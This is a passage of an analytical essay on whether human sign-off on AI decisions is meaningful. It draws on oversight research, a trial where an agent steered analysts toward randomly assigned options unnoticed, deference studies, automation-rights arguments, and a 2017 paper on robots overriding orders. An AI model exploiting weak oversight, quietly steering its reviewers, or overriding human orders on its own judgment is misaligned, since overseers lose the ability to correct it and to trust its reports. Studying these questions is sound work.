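Most people have never consented to their government, so political authority needs another basis. Estlund proposes that a justification for coercion must be acceptable from every "qualified" point of view. This standard excludes the crazy and the vicious but includes some people who are mistaken. Even if the pope had a direct line to God, atheists could reasonably doubt it, so the state couldn't justify coercing them by appealing to Catholic doctrine.

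Whether this protects the bus driver depends on how reasonable it is to doubt the AI. If the system has diagnosed thousands of people and later seizures have confirmed its diagnoses, doubt becomes hard to maintain. Moral and political questions are different because no later event will show who was right.

Estlund also thinks competence matters. If only fairness counted, he points out, we could replace elections with coin flips. A jury's verdict binds people even when it is wrong, but only because trials do better than chance at convicting the guilty. On this account, a physician who was merely guessing would have no claim to decide. The procedure as a whole might still beat chance because she usually follows the AI, but that accuracy would come from the AI.

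*Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* describes how the political philosopher Jason Brennan turned this into an objection. He argued that incompetence may be enough to disqualify someone from power over others, even if expertise is not enough to entitle anyone to it. Brennan had uninformed voters in mind, but his argument implies that the physician could lose her claim to decide without the AI gaining one. The economist Bryan Caplan, in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006), found "because I know best" a more satisfactory answer than "because there are more of us". He also suspected that Estlund's test of acceptability comes close to assuming that democracy is right.

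Estlund's argument doesn't require human review of every case. In *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006), he accepts that some bosses are legitimate. A legislature could presumably authorise an AI to settle diagnoses, much as it lets a laboratory test settle how much alcohol was in a driver's blood. The AI's authority would then come from the legislature, which could withdraw it.

The main rival theory is more favorable to the AI. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz held that authority exists to serve the people under it, a view he revisits in *The Problem of Authority* (2006). Himma sets out two of the theory's main claims in *Just 'cause you're smarter than me doesn't give you a right*. One is that an authority is justified to the extent that people are more likely to do what they have reason to do by following its directives than by relying on their own judgment. The other is that a directive replaces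 the reasons it depends on, so someone who obeys it shouldn't weigh it alongside those reasons.

Raz's account gives human review the weakest support when the reviewer understands the case least. The driver already has a good reason not to lose consciousness at the wheel. If he would act on that reason more reliably by following the AI's diagnosis than by following the physician's, then on Raz's account he should follow the AI's. Nor should the physician combine the AI's verdict with her own hunch or use that hunch to override it, because her opinion about the recordings would add nothing to the verdict of a better judge.

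Raz makes an exception when deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well, as it plausibly is in choosing whom to marry. *Authority and Expertise* adds a practical limit, which is that experts are useful to follow only if people can reliably identify them and work out what their directives require. If that is as hard as answering the original question, people gain nothing by obeying. An AI with a long record on epilepsy could meet this condition, but one that gave advice on how to weigh liberty against safety would struggle to. *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* goes further and argues that Raz's test doesn't capture what makes a democratic government legitimate.

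Estlund and Raz may therefore reach much the same conclusion about a factual question with a checkable record. Both could let the AI's diagnosis stand once a legitimate body had adopted the system, although Estlund's view depends more on that body's approval.

### Reviewing one case or the whole system

Huq reaches a similar position by asking how a right to a human decision would affect everyone, including people who never use it. He cites studies in which probation officers overrode a risk assessment tool and made its predictions less accurate. He also cites American federal sentencing, where the Supreme Court gave judges more discretion in 2005 by making sentencing guidelines advisory. Differences between judges grew sharply after that, almost doubling in some places. The sentencing example is weaker evidence, because differences between judges don't show which sentences were mistaken.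 Huq notes that disparity alone doesn't prove an arrangement flawed.

He suggests replacing the right to a human decision with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", made by a system that meets accepted standards of performance and wasn't trained on flawed data. People would audit the system as a whole rather than review individual cases. In the driver's case, experts would test the AI on thousands of recordings with known outcomes, and they would learn far more from this than one physician could from the driver's recording.

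This answers anyone who wants human review because it seems likely to produce fairer results, but not Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, who are willing to accept worse results so that people judge one another. To answer them, Huq would have to show that the results would be too much worse to accept. He grants that human discretion can keep the law open to revision and slow the use of state power, but he thinks other institutions could do both.

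He also makes an exception for decisions with an ethical element, which he didn't expect machines to be able to make in the foreseeable future. He was writing about the prediction software of 2020. Today's models can argue about ethics at length, so anyone defending the exception now has to show that people should make such decisions whatever machines can do.

### People as the source of human values

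Sophie Bridgers, Rishub Jain, Rory Greig and Rohin Shah, who work on scalable oversight, have a defence of that kind. It concerns where the standard for a good decision comes from:

1. Something is a human value only if people hold it.
2. An AI's action fits human values only if people would consider it desirable.
3. An action that nobody would endorse, even under the best conditions for judging, therefore doesn't fit human values.
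4. To confirm that an AI's actions do fit, someone has to consult people.

The first three steps are close to true by definition. They don't imply that people describe their values well or apply them well under time pressure, and Bridgers and her co-authors accept that people often don't. Bridgers and her co-authors suggest letting people deliberate and get help from AI. For example, people could discuss a series of questions, an AI could turn their answers into draft principles, and the same people could then criticise the draft and its implications for particular situations.

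The fourth step is more doubtful. An AI that could predict how a committee would rule could act on the prediction without convening the committee. People's answers also depend on how the question is framed and what they have recently read, so it isn't clear which conditions count as the best. But we can trust such predictions only if someone checks them against what people actually say, and values change over time. Both are reasons to keep consulting people, though a sample of cases might be enough.

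The driver's diagnosis falls mostly outside this argument, because whether he has epilepsy doesn't depend on what anyone endorses. The value question is how probable the disease has to be before the authority takes his licence, given what he stands to lose and what might happen to his passengers. People can set that threshold once for all drivers without reading brain recordings.

A woman with advanced cancer might have to choose between a treatment that would probably give her fourteen months, many of them painful, and one that would give her eight months in reasonable comfort. An AI may estimate those figures better than any doctor. Whether six more months are worth the pain depends on what she cares about, so here the argument does support involving a person in every case, but that person is the patient. She doesn't need to understand the pharmacology, only what each treatment would be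 like to live through. A human reviewer may share none of her priorities, and an AI that had talked with her for weeks might predict her choice better than he could. If she were unconscious, a sister who knew her well would probably be a better guide than the reviewer.

Allocating the last intensive-care bed is harder, because two patients want it and neither can decide for both. People have to set the standard, but they could do it by agreeing on a public rule or by leaving each case to a reviewer. The claim that values come from people doesn't favour either option, though a public rule would at least lead to the same decision whoever was on duty.

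## The view that human sign-off has become a ritual

The arguments from legitimacy depend on the person who signs a decision really making it, which many critics of human oversight doubt. They think reviewers mostly approve whatever the system recommends, and that when reviewers do step in, it is often for reasons that have little to do with whether the system was right.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that human sign-off has become a ritual. If an AI is right 99% of the time, a perfect reviewer will approve 99% of its recommendations. In the strict sense, a review is a ritual if the reviewer is just as likely to override a correct recommendation as a wrong one. A reviewer who never overrides anything meets this definition, but so can one who overrides often. Suppose an AI gets 900 cases out of 1,000 right and a reviewer overrides 50 of its recommendations. If about 45 of those were correct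 and 5 were wrong, she overrode about 5% of both the correct and the wrong recommendations, as she would have if she had chosen at random.

In the earlier example, a physician signs the AI's diagnosis of epilepsy when deciding whether a bus driver keeps his licence. If she would have signed just as readily had the AI cleared him, her signature is no evidence about his health.

### Rules that ask too much of people

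In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), an influential version of this criticism, Ben Green argues that these policies rest on the unexamined assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. If they can't, the policies protect no one, and they also do harm because a flawed algorithm looks acceptable once a person is supposed to be checking it. In *Humanwashing* (2026), Wilson, Swana and colleagues quote his conclusion that such policies create "a loophole that allows agencies to adopt flawed algorithms" and to avoid answering for the damage.

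Green objects that oversight rules can add perceived legitimacy without adding normative legitimacy. An agency that can point to a reviewer may not have to fix or drop its algorithm, as it might if it had to defend the algorithm on the evidence.

Green's premise is too strong if it means that people never catch anything. Michigan's unemployment fraud accusations were wrong far less often when a person reviewed them. But the software making the accusations was very bad, and reviewers still let through a great many false ones. A good system's occasional mistakes are harder to catch, especially in cases the reviewer couldn't have decided alone.

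Wilson and colleagues criticize careless use of the phrase "human in the loop", which they call "humanwashing" by analogy with greenwashing. The phrase makes sense in robotics, where sensors send information to a controller, the controller sends instructions back to the machine, and a person can be part of that circuit. Most decision systems have no such circuit. Information comes in from many places, a decision goes out, and the phrase leaves unclear what the person saw or could change. It can also mean only that someone is kept informed, as when colleagues keep a person "in the loop" about a project that person doesn't control.

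The label "human in the loop" can also have legal effects. Wilson and colleagues read the EU's data protection law as granting some rights only when a decision is based "solely on automated processing". An organisation that adds a nominal reviewer may therefore leave the person affected with fewer rights than if it had admitted that the machine decided. They suggest asking anyone who mentions a human in the loop what effect that human has and what evidence there is for it.

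### Judging an analysis that someone else has done

Green wrote mainly about algorithms that produce a score or a category. Relins and Birks (2026) argue in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* that general-purpose language models make the problem worse, using policing as their example. Older police systems did one narrow job, such as estimating whether two photographs show the same face, so it was clear what the system contributed to a decision and where an officer's responsibility began. A language model can read the case file, decide which parts matter, and write an assessment, which the officer then has to judge without having done the analysis.

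Suppose a detective asks a model to summarise 3,000 pages of witness statements. The summary may be accurate in every sentence but leave out the one witness who saw a different car. The detective could check each sentence against the file and still miss the omission. To find it, she would have to read all 3,000 pages, and then the model would have saved her no time. Relins and Birks conclude that automating the analysis weakens the oversight meant to contain it, and they want police forces to stop using these models in operations until there is adequate evidence that doing so is safe.

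This dilemma is real when checking takes about as much effort as doing the work, and weaker when there is an easier way to check. A second model could search the file for statements that conflict with the summary, much as an opponent in a debate would, and the detective could read only those. Whether she would then catch enough errors depends on how good the search is.

Over time, the reviewer may also become less able to check anything. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation" in which operators get less practice as a machine does more, so they are least prepared when they have to step in. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply this to AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps and ask a person for approval along the way. Users who face one request after another stop reading them closely. Some experienced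 programmers take an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. As people practise less, their skills and attention decline. Mitchell and colleagues also worry that, because developers use human feedback to train new models, the next model may learn from careless approvals.

Some of the evidence for this view comes from self-reports and from tasks such as essay writing, rather than from formal review. Boredom may also be less of a problem at the final human tier, where reviewers see only the cases the models couldn't settle. But the loss of practice could be worse there. A radiologist who sees only the scans the best model couldn't settle no longer reads the thousands of ordinary scans from which radiologists learn what normal looks like.

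Expertise seems to offer some protection against ritual sign-off. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026) describes 20 professionals who used the same agent on a data science test that a large company gives to job applicants. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to hand in invalid solutions. The experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output, even though this meant finishing less. A reviewer with a queue of cases may not be free to finish fewer of them in order to check each one more carefully.

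### A trial in which a coin chose the AI's opinion

The ideal way to test whether a person's approval means anything is to change the AI's recommendation at random and see whether the person's decision changes with it. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin (2026) did this in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a trial that the AI company Anthropic published in October. They asked 50 professional analysts to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative, using Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and to recommend either extending the programme to all farms or ending it.

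The analysts made four choices about method, each between two defensible options (Turner, 2026, *AI advice and expert judgment*). They could measure yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost, and compare the farms' adjusted levels of output or the changes in output over time. They could also assess the whole membership or only the enrolled farms, and count every farm equally or give more weight to those that produced more. For each choice, and for the final recommendation, a secret coin flip determined which option the agent would favour, and the agent then made the best honest case for that option.

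On the four choices about method, the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with about 50% if the agent had had no influence. Analysts who had already taken a side when the agent disagreed with them switched 60% of the time, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial.

The analysts' explanations gave little hint of this. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's points, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. An auditor reading their explanations would have found sensible reasons from a confident professional, and no sign that a coin toss had played a part.

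The agent had less direct influence on the recommendation. Its leaning shifted that choice by 17 points, which could have been chance (p = 0.069). However, in an exploratory analysis, the agent's leanings on the four earlier choices correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. An analyst could therefore resist the agent at the last step and still reach a conclusion that the earlier coin flips had made likely. A reviewer who sees only the final recommendation may come in after the important choices have been made.

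It's unclear how much of this was deference, because the agent gave real arguments that many analysts may have found convincing. But if the same agent could have convinced them of the opposite after a different coin flip, their agreement is poor evidence that one option was better.

All the options in the trial were also defensible, so following the agent wasn't a mistake, and the trial doesn't show that the analysts missed errors. The agent seems to have made their work much better. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that 55% of the analyses done without the agent had serious flaws in their methods or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time fell from 90 minutes to 65.

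Other limits make it hard to say how large the effect would be elsewhere. The researchers told the agent to take a side, which an ordinary agent might do less firmly. They used one task with artificial data, and the analysts knew the methods but not the subject. They registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 analysts had started. Still, an agent with no assigned side would not have been neutral. KIberblick reports that the agent chose the same five options in 91% of test runs without such instructions. If many organisations rely on one model, their reviewers could all lean the same way and mistake their agreement for confirmation.

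### Doctors and a failing machine

Medical trials come closer to testing whether reviewers catch mistakes, because the cases have right answers. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI. The paper calls them physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. All learned at the start that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests. The researchers then reduced its accuracy to 90% on the first ten sounds, 60% on the second ten, 50% on the third ten and 0% on the last ten.

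The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Afterwards, only 12.5% of them mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable, and 37.5% said so when asked directly about changes in the system.

This review was not a ritual by the strict definition. In the last block, there were two possible answers and the AI's was always wrong, so participants' 58% accuracy means they rejected its advice 58% of the time. The patients would have been far better off with these reviewers than with the broken AI alone. But in the first block, when the AI was working well, the reviewers were about nine percentage points less accurate than the AI. In the other three blocks, they did worse with its advice than participants did without it.

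We know about that last comparison because half of the participants had to classify each sound before they saw the AI's answer. This technique, called cognitive forcing, is meant to stop people from adopting the AI's answer without thinking it through. It didn't help overall, and in the last block this group was right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for the group that saw the AI's answer first. Their initial judgments didn't become significantly less accurate over the trial, so they were often giving up correct answers. Their confidence in those judgments dropped faster than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that these participants responded to the growing disagreement by doubting themselves.

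Other research gives more reason to ask people for their own view first. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which both physicians and laypeople deferred more when they saw the AI's recommendation before forming a judgment. The effect on physicians was particularly strong when a language model explained its answer. In the heart-sound trial, the AI recommended only "normal" or "abnormal". Judging first may keep people from deferring to a persuasive explanation, but not from deferring to a machine they believe is 96% accurate.

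Doctors trained to evaluate AI's answers can still be misled by its errors. *When you work with intelligent machines* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues in which 44 physicians in Pakistan first took a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its answers. Those who had access to accurate advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those who received errors in three of their six cases scored 73.3%. Because everyone took the course, the trial doesn't show how much it helped.

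In the last block of the heart-sound trial, the sound and its picture came from different recordings. The mismatch was supposed to be a further clue that something was wrong, but it may also have confused people. Real systems rarely go from 90% accuracy to zero within 40 cases, and a slower decline would probably be harder to notice.

### The same grade under a different label

Reviewers can also intervene for the wrong reasons. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026), education experts all graded the same student work with the help of the same recommended grades. Some believed the recommendations came from an AI, and the others believed they came from a human grader.

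*Humans Monitoring AI* (Parker, 2026) reports that experts who thought they were supervising an AI intervened more when its grading seemed too harsh, and showed an "equity gap" 22% larger than the other group's. These reviewers were not approving everything, but some of their corrections depended on who they thought had suggested the grade, which had no bearing on the quality of the student's work.

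Outside an experiment, teachers can reasonably treat the two sources differently. If a school knows that its software marks too strictly, teachers should correct it more often than they correct a colleague. But they need evidence about that particular system, not just a general feeling about machines.

### Would the hardest cases be different?

None of these studies covered only cases that the strongest available model had failed to settle. The heart sounds were within the participants' competence, as their unaided results showed. The farming analysis had no wrong options among its main choices, and the grading experiment wasn't limited to work that an AI had failed to grade.

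At the final human tier, the reviewer knows that the AI was unsure, so she has less reason to trust it, but she is also less able to judge the case herself. In the Anthropic trial, the agent stated its position before the analyst had taken one in 77% of decisions, and the researchers thought that many analysts had no opinion yet. A reviewer who can't assess a case is in the same situation every time. On this very thin evidence, more deference seems the likelier result, unless the system shows her its doubts prominently.

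To find out how its own reviewers behave, an organisation can insert known errors into their cases and measure how many they catch, as Neely (2026) suggests in *A human in the loop is not a control*. This works well for ordinary cases but is harder at the final tier, where few cases have a known answer. The licensing authority could, however, use old recordings from people whose later seizures confirmed that they had epilepsy.

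The coin-flip method needs no answer key. The authority could give some physicians a test case in which the AI recommends taking the licence away, and give others the same case with the opposite recommendation. If nearly all the physicians in both groups sign off on the recommendation they see, their signatures carry almost no information about the driver. The method can't show that a review is good, because physicians who ignore the AI and stick to their own opinions would pass the test even if they were wrong.

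### What a signature is still good for

Someone who accepts all this might still want to keep the signature. Even if the reviewer doesn't understand the case, a formal step slows the process, leaves a record, and gives the people affected a name to write to. If the authority has to wait three days for a physician to sign, the driver can use that time to point out that the recording belongs to another patient. Auditors can later search the record for patterns. Schlicker and colleagues think that hospitals and developers, who can monitor a system across many patients, may be better placed to spot a malfunction than a doctor treating a single patient.

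These benefits cost money. Suppose each signature takes £20 of a physician's time and the authority handles 10,000 cases a year, for a total of £200,000. If the delay allows people to correct a serious mistake in one case out of 1,000, the authority prevents ten mistakes at £20,000 each. That might be worth paying when the mistake would end someone's career, but not when it would only delay a parking permit. Delay can also cause harm. If the driver does have epilepsy, his passengers are at risk until the physician signs, so the authority might suspend his licence in the meantime.

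A formal step makes most sense, then, when a decision is hard to reverse, waiting does little harm, and someone outside the process could use the time to object. Even then, the authority could get much of the benefit without asking a physician to approve a diagnosis she can't assess. A fixed waiting period would provide the delay, software could keep the record, and the named person could be the official who chose the system and is able to explain why. (Whether it is fair to blame a reviewer for a case she couldn't judge is a further problem.)

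If the authority does keep the physician's signature, it should at least label it accurately, for example as "received and recorded". "Reviewed and approved" would suggest that a doctor had independently confirmed the diagnosis, which might lead the driver not to appeal.

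## The view that the human tier should be retired where AI judges better

If a reviewer's approval adds nothing, relabelling it only partly solves the problem. Some people would stop asking for it wherever AI judges better, for the sake of those the decision affects. A patient with a tumour wants the scan read correctly, whether by a person or a machine. If a machine reads scans better than the radiologist, giving the radiologist the final decision means that some patients get the wrong treatment.

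This holds even for cases the AI finds hard. Suppose it gets 600 of 1,000 difficult yes-or-no cases right, and a reviewer overrides 100 of its answers. Overriding a right answer makes it wrong, so she improves the total only if more than 50 of those 100 answers were wrong. If she picked them at random, about 60 would have been right, and about 20 more people would get a wrong decision than if she had overridden none.

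### Simple formulas and broken legs

The evidence for this view is much older than today's AI. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared how well experts and simple statistical formulas predicted outcomes such as whether a parolee would reoffend. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the experts or better.

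In the 1960s, Lewis Goldberg showed how simple the formula could be. To tell psychosis from neurosis, he added three scores from a personality questionnaire, subtracted two others, and checked whether the total passed a cut-off. This was right for 70% of 861 patients. The 29 clinicians who judged the same questionnaires averaged 62%, and the best reached 67%.

Robyn Dawes then found that even the weights in such formulas hardly matter. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), he reported that formulas with equal weights, or with random weights of the correct sign, still predicted better than experts. He thought people were good at choosing which factors to consider but bad at combining them, and that experts should therefore choose the formula's inputs and let it decide individual cases.

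The pattern has held up, though it is less one-sided than the famous examples suggest. William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 studies in 2000 and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. Formulas clearly won in between a third and a half of the studies, and experts clearly won in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two performed about equally well, but formulas are cheaper.

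Meehl allowed one exception, for cases where a person knows a decisive fact that the formula lacks. If a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but you know he has just broken his leg, you should ignore the formula.

The exception matters at the final human tier because using it takes no special competence. A physician who can't read brain recordings can still override a diagnosis of epilepsy if the technician tells her that an electrode had come loose. But Dawes, David Faust and Meehl concluded in 1989 that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula find too many exceptions, and lose more accuracy on the false ones than they gain on the real ones.

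A language model can also read a note about the broken leg, so it leaves fewer real exceptions than Meehl's formulas did. The remaining exceptions involve information that nobody wrote down. Someone who wants to retire the human tier could argue that the physician should pass on what the technician told her and let the AI decide again. This would use her knowledge without giving her an override.

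All these comparisons relied on outcomes that people could observe later. Researchers could look up which parolees had reoffended, although they couldn't know which prisoners denied parole would have reoffended. For many cases at the final tier, the outcome comes years later or never, so nobody can run the comparison that made Meehl's case persuasive.

### A right to the better decision-maker

In *Automation Rights*, Lobel (2024), a law professor at the University of San Diego, proposes a legal right to demand AI, and sometimes a duty to use it, where evidence shows that it outperforms people. The law would also forbid human intervention in some circumstances. She finds it perverse that legislators insist most firmly on a human in the loop when the stakes are highest, because an inferior decision-maker does the most damage there.

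Her main complaint is that critics apply a double standard, measuring AI against perfection when they should measure it against the people who do the job now. She would compare AI and people on their results, how many people each can serve, how well each can explain itself, how easily others can trace its failures, how fast it is likely to improve, and who is liable. Lobel's shorter statement, *The Case for Automation Rights*, adds the protection of rights such as equality and privacy.

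The number of people served may be the most powerful item on that list. Many patients have no doctor, so comparing an AI only with a good doctor leaves them out. Even if the AI is slightly worse than a good doctor, it may be far better for these patients than no doctor at all.

Lobel, in *The Law of AI for Good*, presents the right to an automated decision as a complement to the right to a human one. The two rights can conflict. If one applicant for housing assistance demands an automated decision and another demands a human one, the agency has to run both systems and may give the applicants different answers on the same facts. A duty to automate would avoid this by overriding the second applicant's wishes, but Lobel would have to defend it against everyone who values human judgment for reasons other than accuracy.

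Her examples vary in strength. She cites a US government estimate that human error accounts for 94% of serious road crashes, but that figure doesn't measure how many crashes an automated driver would cause on the same roads. In another example, an algorithm helped caseworkers investigate child abuse, which supports giving people better tools more than it supports removing people.

Her best example is aviation. Airliners may fly with only 1,000 feet of vertical separation if their instruments are accurate enough and the autopilot is flying. Lobel calls this a humans-out-of-the-loop rule, and it does take moment-to-moment control away from the pilots just when precision matters most. But the pilots are still in the cockpit, trained and able to take over, and they remain in charge of the aircraft.

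Legal judgments seem harder to automate, because no later event shows that a judge was right. In *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), Eugene Volokh, another law professor, proposes that a panel of experts compare opinions by an AI with opinions by human judges, without knowing which are which. If the AI's opinions persuade the panel at least as well as those of ordinary competent judges, he thinks we should accept it as a judge, whatever goes on inside it, since we don't know much about what goes on inside human judges either.

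This is a sensible test for cases the panel can follow. In cases it can't follow, the test measures how persuasive the AI is, and the AI may have become persuasive without becoming right. In Anthropic's coin-flip trial, described earlier, professional analysts mostly adopted whichever defensible option the agent had been told to favour. A similar panel could approve an AI judge that argued well for either side.

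### An assistant that disregards some orders

Lobel and Volokh compare people with machines as judges. A different argument concerns what a person giving an order actually wants. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a person who knows her values but sometimes gives an order that doesn't serve them. The machine isn't given those values and has to learn them from her orders.

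One kind of machine does whatever she orders. Another works out from all her orders so far what she most likely cares about, and does what serves that best. Milli and colleagues call the difference the autonomy advantage:

Δ = expected value of the machine's own choice − expected value of following the order

They prove that if the machine's model of her is correct and it uses all the evidence properly, Δ is never negative. Pure obedience is the best policy only if she never makes a mistake. As the machine learns, it eventually obeys her only when her order is the best available. The more erratic she is, the more it can eventually gain for her, but the more slowly it learns, because her orders are less reliable evidence of what she wants.

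A physician at a licensing authority might clear forty drivers with one mild abnormality in their recordings, then suspend a forty-first late on a Friday. A system that simply follows her decisions would carry out the suspension, but one that has learned from her record would treat it as a probable slip and let the man keep his licence.

But perhaps she suspended him because he drives a school bus, and the system has no field for the type of vehicle, so it will treat every such decision as a slip, however careful she is. This is the same problem as Meehl's broken leg, except that the system can overrule the person who knows the missing fact. In their simulations, Milli and colleagues found that a machine whose model omits things the person cares about can do worse than one that simply obeys. Irrelevant extra features did much less harm. They made the machine more obedient than necessary,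 but it still did better than one that always obeyed.

As a safeguard, Milli and colleagues suggest that the machine obey for a trial period (ten orders in their simulation) while checking how often its model can account for the person's first order in a situation. If the model often can't, it is probably missing something, and the machine should go on obeying. They conclude that machines should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should err towards obedience for now.

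That advice is from 2017, and today's systems represent what people care about in far more detail. The mathematics still applies, though, because nobody can list everything that might matter to a reviewer in a hard case. The model also assumes that the machine is trying to serve the person, so a proof that disobedience benefits her offers no reassurance when that is in doubt.

### Prescriptions in Utah

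Some organisations have started to reduce human review. In October 2026, Utah let an AI from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions. Patients photograph their faces and answer questions about their medical history, and the app scores how severe the acne is. *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) reports that doctors stay in the loop for the first 100 prescriptions, review prescriptions afterwards until the 500th, and then check only a sample. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) gives the price as $4.99 a month, which few doctors could match.

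The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives a somewhat different account. At first, two independent physicians must approve every prescription. To move to the next stage, the AI has to agree with physicians at least 95% of the time and never miss a case it should have stopped. At the last stage, physicians audit at least 10% of prescriptions every month, along with every reported harm or disagreement.

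These numbers limit what anyone can learn. If physicians find no serious error in 100 cases, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 3% (at the usual 95% confidence). After 500 clean cases, it could be as high as 0.6%. That rate may be good enough for a skin cream. Utah has also tightened its evidence requirements for another company, Doctronic, which uses AI to renew existing prescriptions. Doctronic could originally advance after 250 prescriptions in total, but it now needs 250 in each group of medicines, so a good record on blood-pressure pills no longer counts towards antidepressants.

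A bigger difficulty is that agreement with physicians doesn't measure accuracy. For a third company, Legion Health, the Utah Department of Commerce requires more than 98% agreement over the first 250 requests and more than 99% over the next 1,000. Suppose physicians are right about 95% of yes-or-no requests. An AI that was always right would agree with them 95% of the time and fail, while one that copied all their mistakes would pass. The test can show that an AI is about as good as physicians, which may be all Utah needs, but it can't show that the AI is better, so it can't trigger the duty Lobel has in mind. If physicians tend to approve whatever they see, their agreement is weak evidence even that the AI is as good as they are.

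The early safety record is reassuring, but it provides little evidence of how safe the AI would be without doctors. After about three months, the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious incidents and rated the disagreements between the AI and clinicians as minor-to-moderate risks at worst. A clinician was still authorising every renewal, so these results reflect the AI and clinicians working together. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

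In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce refused, saying that a physician was still reviewing every refill (*DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). That answers the immediate worry, but it relies on the safeguard that the pilot is meant to phase out. Eric Bressman, a physician whom Sunil quotes, doesn't object to AI prescribing itself, but he and other experts want it to meet standards as rigorous as those for human doctors.

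Utah is also reducing human review of routine cases while leaving difficult ones to doctors. Nolla's AI must stop or hand over if the patient is under 18, is pregnant, or has severe acne, and patients can ask for a human physician at any time. Someone who wants to retire the final human tier would have to defend taking the difficult cases away from doctors, and none of the Utah pilots tests that.

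### Code review at Anthropic

Software offers a better measure of success, because bad code eventually breaks something. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) describes how Anthropic checks changes to Claude Code, its programming agent. Claude now writes about 90% of the agent's code. Claude runs the tests, and a second agent reviews the change without seeing the work that led to it. Several agents then look for bugs in parallel, and others vote on what they find. A separate security review follows. Finally, a classifier estimates the risk and decides whether zero, one or two people must approve the change.

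The team wants most changes to involve at most one person, who can be the author, without any rise in faults. It tracks incidents and how many changes engineers later have to undo. Between June and September 2026, the number of changes more than doubled while the share that engineers undid fell by more than 40%.

These are good results, but total breakage may not have fallen. Suppose the team used to merge 1,000 changes a month and undo 50. If the number of changes doubled and the share undone fell by exactly 40%, the team would now merge 2,000 and undo 60. Wang gives no comparison with similar changes that people reviewed in full, so the improvement could have come from better models, better tests or the new process. The results also leave out flaws that nobody has noticed yet.

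Outcomes can sometimes show whether AI judges better, even when no person can check its reasoning. Engineers can tell that a release crashed without understanding the code. As paddo (2026) notes in *Claude Reviewing Claude*, Anthropic also turns past incidents into tests for its AI reviewer and keeps only changes that raise the reviewer's score. This method works where failures show up soon and can be undone. It is less suited to parole decisions, where a wrongful refusal goes unseen, or to surgery, which can't be reversed.

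The old human review wasn't a high standard either. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, customers reported that their overstretched developers only skimmed many changes. At Anthropic, only 16% of changes received substantive comments before the company introduced automated review, and 54% did afterwards. More comments don't necessarily mean more real bugs found, but it would be unfair to compare AI review with careful human review that seldom happened.

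Here, too, people review the changes where a mistake would do the most harm. Changes to billing and to the automatic updater always need a person's approval, and an agent's approval never counts as a substitute. In July, Willison reported that the team still reviewed critical changes by hand and relied on automated review mainly for the outer layers of the product. But risk is different from difficulty, so a person must approve even a one-line billing change that is easy to understand, while a baffling change to a minor feature may need no human approval.

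### One mistake in every copy

Replacing many reviewers with many copies of one model can remove an unplanned protection, the independence of the reviewers' mistakes. Suppose each of five reviewers misses a certain bug 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all five will miss it about one time in 3,000. If they are copies with the same blind spot, all five may miss it 20% of the time, and their unanimous vote will look like strong evidence that the code is fine.

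The developer who writes as paddo makes this objection to Anthropic's process, in which every AI reviewer he could identify is Claude. In his tests, one Claude model failed the same two checks on a change in all four runs, while a Google model passed them each time. He then looked through his logs for changes that a second company's model had reviewed after Claude. In 29 of 51 such reviews, the second model found a serious bug. One made the software count a refund twice.

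He admits that his numbers are rough. Twelve of the 29 came from a single large change, some bugs were introduced between the two reviews, and Claude judged which findings were real. But shared blind spots are plausible even without precise figures, and they do more harm at scale. A doctor's mistake about a drug harms her own patients, while the same mistake in a model that prescribes drugs could harm patients across a whole state.

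This is an argument for variety, which another model can also provide. A different company's model costs far less than a human reviewer and can read every change. That isn't a complete answer, because every model from every company failed on one of paddo's test changes. A person might or might not have caught that fault. Whether people's mistakes differ enough from the models' to make human review worth paying for needs to be measured.

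### Giving up the cases without giving up control

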